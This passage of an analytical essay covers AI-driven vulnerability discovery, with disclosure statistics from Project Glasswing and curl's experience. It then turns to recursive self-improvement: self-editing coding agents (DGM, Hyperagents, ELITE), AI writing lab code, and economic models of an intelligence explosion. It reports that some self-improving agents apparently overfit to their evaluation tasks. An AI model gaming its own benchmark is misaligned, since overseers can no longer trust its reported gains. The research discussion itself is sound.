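Comparing companies with and without access to a model can remove some of these uncertainties. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of them, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's rules barred from using any of its models. Mosk measured how much each group's monthly vulnerability disclosures grew after the launch and attributed the difference in growth to access. Anything that raised disclosures by the same proportion in both groups cancels out.

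By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120 percent. The 13 organisations had each been disclosing an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more. Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups' disclosure rates were already diverging. The estimate falls to about 100 percent without Google and rises to about 140 percent without the Linux Foundation, so Google's increase was larger than average and the Linux Foundation's smaller. Stenberg's slides give examples from the spring, when Google fixed 127 flaws in Chrome, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20. Microsoft fixed 167, close to its record.

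The increase did not fade during the study. Compared with February, the gap between the groups was about 27 percent in the first month of access, 68 percent in the second, and from about 62 to 189 percent in later months. If the model had quickly exhausted what it could find, disclosures should have started to drop by September, when the study ends.

But disclosures can stay high after discovery slows. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 organisations. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 would take almost two years, even if nobody found more in the meantime. The study is therefore better evidence of the burst's size than of its duration.

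Mosk also checked whether companies were releasing vulnerabilities they had long known about. Companies usually reserve an official number when they confirm a flaw and publish the details later. The typical wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, and vulnerabilities that had waited more than three months did not become more common. The shorter wait makes it unlikely that companies were releasing an old backlog. It doesn't prove that they fixed flaws faster, because a company may reserve the number late.

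An AI can check some kinds of vulnerability much more easily than others. A mistake in handling memory often causes a crash, whereas a missing permission check may have no visible effect. Mosk expected AI to do best at finding flaws that an automatic test could confirm. Disclosures of these flaws rose by about 130 percent, but disclosures of flaws that no automatic test could confirm also rose, by about 105 percent. The new finders were apparently not limited to bugs that cause a crash.

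### Who found the extra bugs

If Mythos Preview caused the increase, the organisations' own security teams should have found many more bugs, and they did. Each organisation published about 4 vulnerabilities a month found by its own staff before it had access to the model, and about 32 a month afterwards. But outside researchers, who had no access, also reported roughly three times as many vulnerabilities to these organisations. Internal finds made up only about a third of the total increase, or two-fifths counting vulnerabilities with no credited finder as internal.

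Much of the increase in outside reports came from new researchers. Reports from researchers with no credited vulnerability in 2024 quadrupled, while reports involving established researchers doubled. This fits Maillart and colleagues' finding that new searchers matter more than persistent ones. The newcomers may also have been using public AI models, which were improving over the same period.

Mosk estimates that the launch led established researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing organisations' code to report 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to stay active. The simplest explanation is that internal teams had already found many of the bugs these researchers would have reported. Bugs still remained, though, since newcomers were finding more in the code than ever.

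The comparison with Chinese companies does not rule out other causes. Chinese companies had weaker AI models, so the estimate measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over those models, not over working without AI. Mosk also compared the Glasswing organisations with 26 large companies outside China, most of which could use the best public models, and found an increase of only about 40 percent. That comparison stops in May, before the effect was largest, and has a wide margin of error. Still, it suggests that some of the rise came from AI tools that anyone could buy.

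Organisations with access to the model also had reasons to put in more effort. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an organisation that joins a well-publicised security project may assign more people to it. Mosk can compare organisations with and without access, but can't separate the model's effect from the effects of the money and attention that came with it.

### One small program, many searches

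curl, the data-transfer program that Stenberg leads, has only about 185,000 lines of code and runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. People had searched it thoroughly long before AI became useful, and still missed a great deal. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, counted 87 vulnerabilities in the version released at the end of 2013, none of which its developers knew about when they released it.

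Many finders have searched curl, a small program, so we can see from it what a new finder adds after others have finished. The table lists four searches whose results the curl project has described.

| Date | Finder | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle | 809 possible issues | About 15 percent were real problems |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 confirmed (minor), 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
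| June 2026 | A specialist using AI for a week | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability confirmed within days |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 confirmed (all minor), 36 ordinary bugs, 4 mistaken reports |

After the first of these searches, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025 already mentioned "a diminishing return", because the developers had made most of the easy fixes. By May, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg's team had expected Mythos Preview to find more than it did. Aisle, which sells a competing tool, was not surprised by the result and told SecurityWeek that the easy bugs were "long gone".

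The curl project kept finding vulnerabilities, even though it would have been reasonable to conclude that few were left. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 counted 18 waiting for the next release. The release after that, in early September, fixed 9, and Stenberg (2026) announced another 22 for October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Unless the developers had introduced most of these after May, the scan with Mythos Preview had missed dozens of vulnerabilities. Aisle alone found 35 over about a year. One of its audits found 24, and curl fixed 18 of them in a single release.

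Curl still had a severe vulnerability after a long run of minor finds. It was one of the October vulnerabilities, and the first that the project had rated so highly since 2023. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source programs. Stenberg thought that using it to run an attacker's code would be very difficult in practice and that a crash was more likely, but the project still brought its release forward by two weeks.

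The same service sent the 45 reports in November, after curl had formally enrolled. Anthropic had rated one medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg's team agreed that 41 described real problems but accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all low severity. One report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg considered leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

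By late November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about a third of all it had confirmed since 1998. Any one search often yielded little, but new tools and new people kept the total high.

### How curl's rules changed the count

In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May, curl was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were also much better than in 2025, when many described functions that didn't exist or crashes that never happened. curl had stopped taking reports through the HackerOne platform in February and returned in March, so one reader asked what the project had changed to improve them. Stenberg (2026) answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

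That answer covers only the spring. The project changed its rules later in the year, and the counts changed too. In July, the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports because they were exhausted. They fixed 18 vulnerabilities in the eight weeks up to the June release, 9 in the ten weeks that included the pause, and 22 in the six weeks after that. Over the last two periods combined, they fixed about two a week, much as they had before the pause, although the weekly rate appears to quadruple from one period to the next.

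The project also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many AI reports describe strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and the maintainers increasingly treat these as ordinary bugs. In November, they classed 80 percent of OSS Scanner's reports as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of reports earlier in the year. The difference is due partly to the stricter standard and partly to the scanner. Nobody has graded the earlier reports by the new standard, so the low number of confirmed vulnerabilities in November is poor evidence that curl was running out of them.

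Whenever curl announced a set of fixes, researchers gave them to AI models and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code or gaps in the fixes. Finding and fixing one bug therefore helped researchers find others, as in Kapur and Garg's model, but the AI models themselves did not improve.

### Are the newly found bugs getting younger?

Counts depend on how many people are searching and what they choose to report, so Stenberg proposed a different test in April 2026. When someone finds a vulnerability, the project works out when it entered the code. If the tools can find almost everything, they should soon run out of old vulnerabilities and find only recent ones, so the average age of the vulnerabilities they find should fall towards zero.

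There was no sign of this at the time. In a post from the day before, archived by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer security response centre, Stenberg said that four of the eight vulnerabilities curl had just published were more than 20 years old. In *Daniel's week* of 8 May 2026, he described the trend as stable, with an average age of eight years and a median of seven. He concluded that curl was not close to being free of bugs, but warned that a single project is weak statistical evidence.

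However, the test reacts slowly. In the earlier example, a program has 1,000 undiscovered defects and programmers add 10 a month. The old finder discovers 1 percent of the undiscovered defects each month, so defects are on average 100 months old, a little over eight years, when it finds them. The new finder searches ten times as fast.

| Months with the new tool | Defects found per month | Average age when found |
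|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.3 years |
| 12 | 37 | 7.7 years |
| 24 | 18 | 5.5 years |
| 36 | 12 | 3.1 years |
| 48 | 11 | 1.7 years |

After a year, the discovery rate has dropped by 63 percent, but the average age of the defects found has barely changed, because most still come from the old stock, whose defects are now a year older. The average age falls quickly only once new defects make up a large share of the finds. We would therefore expect it to be flat in May 2026, within months of the improvement in AI tools, even if the tools were using up the old stock fast.

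Stenberg's graph changes even more slowly because it averages all the vulnerabilities curl has ever reported. If 200 vulnerabilities have an average age of eight years and the next 20 are brand new, the average falls only to 7.3 years. Plotting each year's finds separately would show a change sooner.

A finder that detects types of defects earlier tools missed can raise the average age of the defects found for a while. Suppose developers have added one type of defect at a steady rate for 28 years and no finder could detect it. The first tool that can will find defects with an average age of 14 years. Older finds might therefore mean that the tools had improved, not that progress had stopped.

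The average age of the defects found can also fall without any change in the number of old ones. Mozilla planned to scan each change to Firefox as developers make it. Such scans catch new defects within days, which lowers the average age even if thousands of old ones remain. To avoid this problem, one would have to count the old defects found with a fixed amount of searching, not just measure their share of the total.

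Mosk uses the number of product versions that contain a vulnerability as a rough proxy for its age. Disclosures of vulnerabilities present in many versions rose by about 80 percent, somewhat less than disclosures overall. The Glasswing organisations were finding many long-lived flaws, but the increase in disclosures was not concentrated among those flaws.

Stenberg also suggested watching the number of ordinary bug fixes, which should drop once tools have found most of the bugs. It has not dropped: the curl project made 302 fixes in the 70 days before its September release, about four a day, and more than 200 in just over three weeks in the autumn, about nine a day. Summer holidays probably lowered the first rate, and the large number of AI reports raised the second.

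### How long could the finds continue?

The AI system found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Mozilla's code that people and fuzzers had missed. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in April 2026 that "defects are finite" and that developers could now hope to find them all. Mozilla later said, more cautiously, that it had not yet found them all but was pleased with the direction.

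In October, Stenberg saw no end to the reports and did not expect them to decrease within the next several months, though he wrote in his slides that the wave will "probably" slow eventually. He says curl's options and protocols can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, which AI models will keep trying. A reader replying to his April post predicted that by the end of 2026 serious issues would again be only occasional, though minor reports would be more common than before.

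Holley and Stenberg are partly counting different things. The code contains a finite number of mistakes, but a program can do things its documentation doesn't mention in a practically unlimited number of odd situations. The developers decide whether each such case counts as a defect. Reports may never stop for a project that accepts every case, but they could become rare quite soon for one that counts only flaws likely to hurt someone.

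curl's record points in that direction. Stenberg's slides say that new findings tend to be less serious, and AI mostly reports problems that no user has run into. The severe flaw in October is a reason not to rely on this too much, and so is the fact that curl's maintainers were raising their standards at the same time. Firefox is much larger, and in April it had only just begun a thorough search of this kind, so two-thirds of its finds being rated high severity does not contradict curl's experience.

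How often attackers exploited the vulnerabilities is another measure of how useful the extra finds were. In Mosk's study, attackers had been exploiting 1.4 percent of the Glasswing organisations' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so the share could have fallen only because more harmless ones were disclosed. If attackers were also searching harder with AI, keeping the number steady would still have been an achievement. Without a record of attackers' effort, we can't tell which happened.

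## What AI systems have gained by improving themselves

The argument for runaway improvement requires an AI that works on itself, but repairs to Firefox and curl did not improve the AI models that found the bugs. Researchers have built small systems that do work on themselves, and the large AI companies now use their models to write much of the code behind the next ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* suggests a good test for such systems, which is whether a change the system keeps also affects how it produces the next improvement.

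### Agents that edit their own code

Most of these experiments let the AI edit its scaffold, the software around the model, but not the model's weights. *Dalek* (2026) describes an early example called STOP. STOP starts with a program that improves other programs according to a score, then has that program improve its own code. The average score rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

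Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which keeps an archive of every working version of an agent. Each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, and DGM scores the new version on a coding test. The underlying model and the rules for keeping agents and picking parents never change.

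The best agent solved 50 percent of SWE-bench tasks after 80 rounds, up from 20 percent at the start. In these tasks, agents fix reported problems in real programs. The table also shows results for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and for versions of the system with one feature changed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
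| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 40% | 30% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23% | 14% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when improved agents made the changes, compared with 19 points when the starting agent made every change. Of the new versions the improved agents produced, 51 percent could still edit code, compared with 33 percent of those the starting agent produced. This is evidence that improving an AI agent can make it better at improving AI agents.

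This evidence is still modest. The SWE-bench comparison rests on single runs, and the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with a fixed modifier. Feedback also didn't help when the system kept only its latest version, because a bad change then left the agent worse at making the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that gains tapered off quickly with a fixed modifier, but they left open whether the full system would have kept improving after 80 rounds.

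In DGM, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the system edit that procedure too, and the system added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. The researchers then applied the procedure it had developed on paper reviewing and robotics to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. It still produced better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improved procedure rather than from the agents that had done the earlier tasks. So the system had learned something general about making improvements. On Polyglot, however, it gained about as much as DGM, and the researchers write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

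### Where the gains level off

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared DGM with two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates a version of the agent by how well its descendants perform. ELITE, their own system, doesn't test new versions on coding tasks during the search. Each round, it writes seven separate changes to the same agent, compares the code and combines the changes that fit together. Automatic checks then confirm that the result runs. All three systems started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

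| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 | $8 |
| ELITE without its checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | – | – |

DGM and HGM used results on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and their final scores came from the same tasks. They gained almost nothing on the other two tests, so they had probably adapted to those 60 tasks. ELITE kept about a third of its gain on one of the other two tests and a fifth on the second. Gains transferred better in the original DGM experiments, where the agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot.

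Ren and colleagues followed one ELITE run round by round. The first change that passed the checks raised the number of tasks solved from 36 to 49 out of 60. The next four changes, two of which lowered the score, added only three tasks in total. Returns fell even as a share of the tasks left to solve, from 13 of 24 for the first change to 3 of 11 for the next four combined, so the 60-task maximum doesn't fully explain the slowdown. In a second experiment, with a stronger starting agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, the first change added one task, the next two added four and the last three added two. These numbers are too small to establish the shape of the curve, but they show no sign of acceleration.

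*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that improvement must saturate when a system with frozen weights can edit only its scaffold. If performance runs from 0 to 1 and an agent starts at 0.6, its total gains can't exceed 0.4. Running many copies of the model with different scaffolds doesn't raise the ceiling. The proof would hold for any score with a maximum, so it doesn't show how soon a particular agent will stop improving. A better model can help a great deal. DGM's best agent scored 50 percent on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the two scores come from separate tests. The starting agent scored about 20 percent with either model.

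The last row of the table shows how much self-modification depends on catching bad changes. Without its checks, ELITE produced agents worse than the one it started with. In the run Ren and colleagues followed, one of the seven changes tried in the first successful round cut the score to 3 percent.

### Were these repairs?

Most of the changes were new features, although each round began with a failed task, as debugging does. DGM's starting agent could view or replace only whole files, and its tool for doing so worked as intended. The system added a way to view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also added a way to make several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and have a model choose the best one.

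Some of ELITE's changes are closer to repairs. One let the agent read a command's complete output, and another told it whether the command had reported an error. An agent that can't see error reports has a weak oracle, so the second change could help it with every later bug.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their starting agent simple, to leave room for improvement. DGM's best agent performed about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers. Much of DGM's early progress may therefore have come from adding features that good agents already had. An agent that starts with those features has fewer easy improvements left to find.

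### AI work on the code behind the models

A scaffold is a small part of an AI system. AI has also been improving the code that trains and runs the model, which matters more. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) had Gemini models propose changes to programs and used automatic tests to select the best. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by 1 percent. That calculation must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 percent.

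The AI companies' own accounts from 2026 report much larger numbers, but these measure different things. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Company | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Code written |
| Anthropic | A typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Code written |
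| Anthropic | Research staff estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold | Output, by self-report |
| Anthropic | Claude made over 800 fixes that would have taken a person four years | Time saved, by one engineer's estimate |
| Anthropic | Claude made a small training program 52 times as fast, up from 3 times a year earlier | Capability on one narrow task |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work | Effort |

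Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the true gain in output was somewhat below fourfold. Neither company measures how much better its next model became because AI worked on it.

The 800 fixes are the clearest case of repair. They made one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousand times rarer, which greatly improved reliability but didn't obviously make Claude better at finding bugs. Claude also debugs the systems that train models. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. Such repairs speed up research, which may lead to a better debugger sooner, but they don't improve the debugger directly.

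Anthropic also tested an automatic Claude reviewer on the company's past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

The test with the small training program compares models more fairly than most of these figures because Anthropic gives each new model the same kind of starting code, the same goal and the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude's speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times within a year, which shows that it became far better at this kind of work. Anthropic warns that the numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and don't represent savings in real training. They also don't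 measure how much of Claude's improvement came from its own earlier work.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on agents rose from roughly $160 a day in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase came from training a new model, not from agents gradually improving their own tools. Agents' earlier work may have contributed to the new model, but that feedback takes as long as developing a model.

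### Research returns and the number r

To ask whether the whole process could run away, economists combine every kind of software improvement into one number, the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software is twice as efficient if the same computers can do twice as much AI work. If I is the total research effort, then software efficiency S follows

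S ∝ I^r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r with an example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the total time never exceeds 8 months. r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Research gets harder in both, but in the second the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

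The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. The earlier compounding model has the same condition, with r equal to γ/θ. Below 1, efficiency can still grow at an increasing rate, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If AI does all the research, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to t^(r/(1−r)), where t is time. Growth is linear when r is 0.5 and proportional to t⁴ when r is 0.8.

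Economists often say that ideas get harder to find. As with defects, people tend to make the easy discoveries first. But r measures percentage gains, not the number of ideas. A late idea that makes training 5 percent cheaper gives the same percentage gain as an early one that does so, whereas a late bug fix usually prevents far fewer failures than an early one. So ideas could arrive more and more slowly for the same effort while r stayed above 1.

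Each increase in computing power also lets researchers try methods that nobody could test before, much as bug hunters move to programs that nobody has searched. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would run out of easy improvements, and r would fall.

### Is r above 1?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. It then adjusts this figure for a future in which AI does all the research using a fixed supply of computers.

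| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Scaffolds and other improvements after the main training add to the gain | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

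The median of 1.2 is just above the threshold, and the adjustments are much larger than that difference. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

Ho and Whitfill, of the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Earlier studies often estimated research effort by counting papers in a field, but ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, use a technique called residual connections that owes much to work on images. Counting only the effort at AI companies leaves out the academic research they rely on. Data on output often give only an average rate of progress over several years. These errors could make estimates of r too high or too low.

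The model may also fail under extreme conditions. Economists designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no firm limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough AI researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to finish. It is also unclear how to convert greater intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers.

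Computing power makes the biggest difference. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at AI companies and human labour for one-third. If AI multiplied the labour but computing stayed the same, only that third would grow, so they would divide r by three. All their estimates would then fall below 1. Forethought lowers r much less for the same reason, from 4 to 3. Dividing by three at that step would give 1.3, and the next adjustment would lower it to about 0.75. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well extra labour can replace extra computing.

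Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. Another would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. They also propose measuring how much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. These experiments would separate causes that have historically changed together, though testing a method at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model.

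### How much could repairs contribute?

The estimates of r cover all improvements in software, including new algorithms and better data, so they don't measure what repairs alone could do. Forethought assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing. Repairs account for part of the software half.

A rough calculation suggests that fixing ordinary bugs contributes only a small part of AI progress. According to Forethought, *effective compute*, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year. If bugs in the training code waste a quarter of the computing power, fixing them all would make training a third more productive, equal to about six weeks of progress at that rate. If they waste half, fixing them would equal about three and a half months. The gain comes only once unless new code introduces new bugs, in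 which case many of the fixes only restore what was lost.

Repairs can add more indirectly, by keeping bugs from ruining experiments. If bugs ruin one experiment in five, removing them gives researchers 25 percent more usable results from the same computers. Research stays faster for as long as the code stays clean, but it doesn't keep speeding up.

The share is much larger if every wrong answer from a model counts as a defect, because then nearly all training is repair. But under that definition, the question becomes whether AI research in general runs into diminishing returns.

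### What slows the loop

Computing power already limits research at the large companies. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI also reports that each researcher was running more experiments than ever, but its supply of computers had grown too, so agents can't explain all of the increase.

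Better software can ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But small experiments can mislead. Anthropic gave a team of agents a safety problem in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result, while two researchers working for a week closed 23 percent. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

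Testing the results is expensive too. In the DGM experiment, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so testing them would have cost about $14,000, nearly two-thirds of the budget. A self-improving system can save on tests only by accepting more mistakes. ELITE saved time by skipping these tests, but it accepted two changes that made its agent worse.

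Training a new model takes months, and Ord showed that delays of this kind rule out the most extreme forms of growth. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could use ten times as much effective compute and still finish in a third of the time.

Reliance on people is another limit. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the company's code. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

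The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a broader argument from such limits in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. Lambert wrote that runaway improvement requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger gains than the last and nothing is lost. He expects losses to accumulate. AI can optimise a single score, but good researchers have to balance many goals. Similar agents tend to propose similar ideas, so adding more of them helps less and less. People will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computers.

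The evidence supports the point about similar agents. ELITE's average score over the three tests rose from 70.5 to 74.8 percent when Ren and colleagues had it consider five changes per round instead of three. The score was 76.1 percent with seven changes and 75.6 percent with nine. The evidence on judgement is less clear. Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models for a better next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

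Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential, but what that implies for r depends on how progress is measured. A straight line in software efficiency would mean an r of about 0.5, while a straight line in the number of doublings would mean exponential growth and an r of 1. Losses can lower r without bringing it below 1, so Lambert's argument makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

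### Why forecasters disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In a debate Patel hosted later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

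AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Erdil and Matthew Barnett had argued in 2025 that a shortage of computing power could hold back AI research, and Forethought describes them as doubting that an explosion driven by software alone could improve algorithms more than tenfold. The two views differ mainly on whether AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment, so a better mathematician can make progress mostly by thinking more. A new training method may need a large experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

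Forethought takes a middle position. In its model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so even an explosion eventually slows. It gives about a 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Ho and Whitfill's experiment with random computing budgets would test the assumption behind all these forecasts. Patel's timetable would look more plausible if researchers with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, and if those improvements still worked at full scale. Erdil's timetable would look more plausible if researchers' output fell roughly in line with their budgets.
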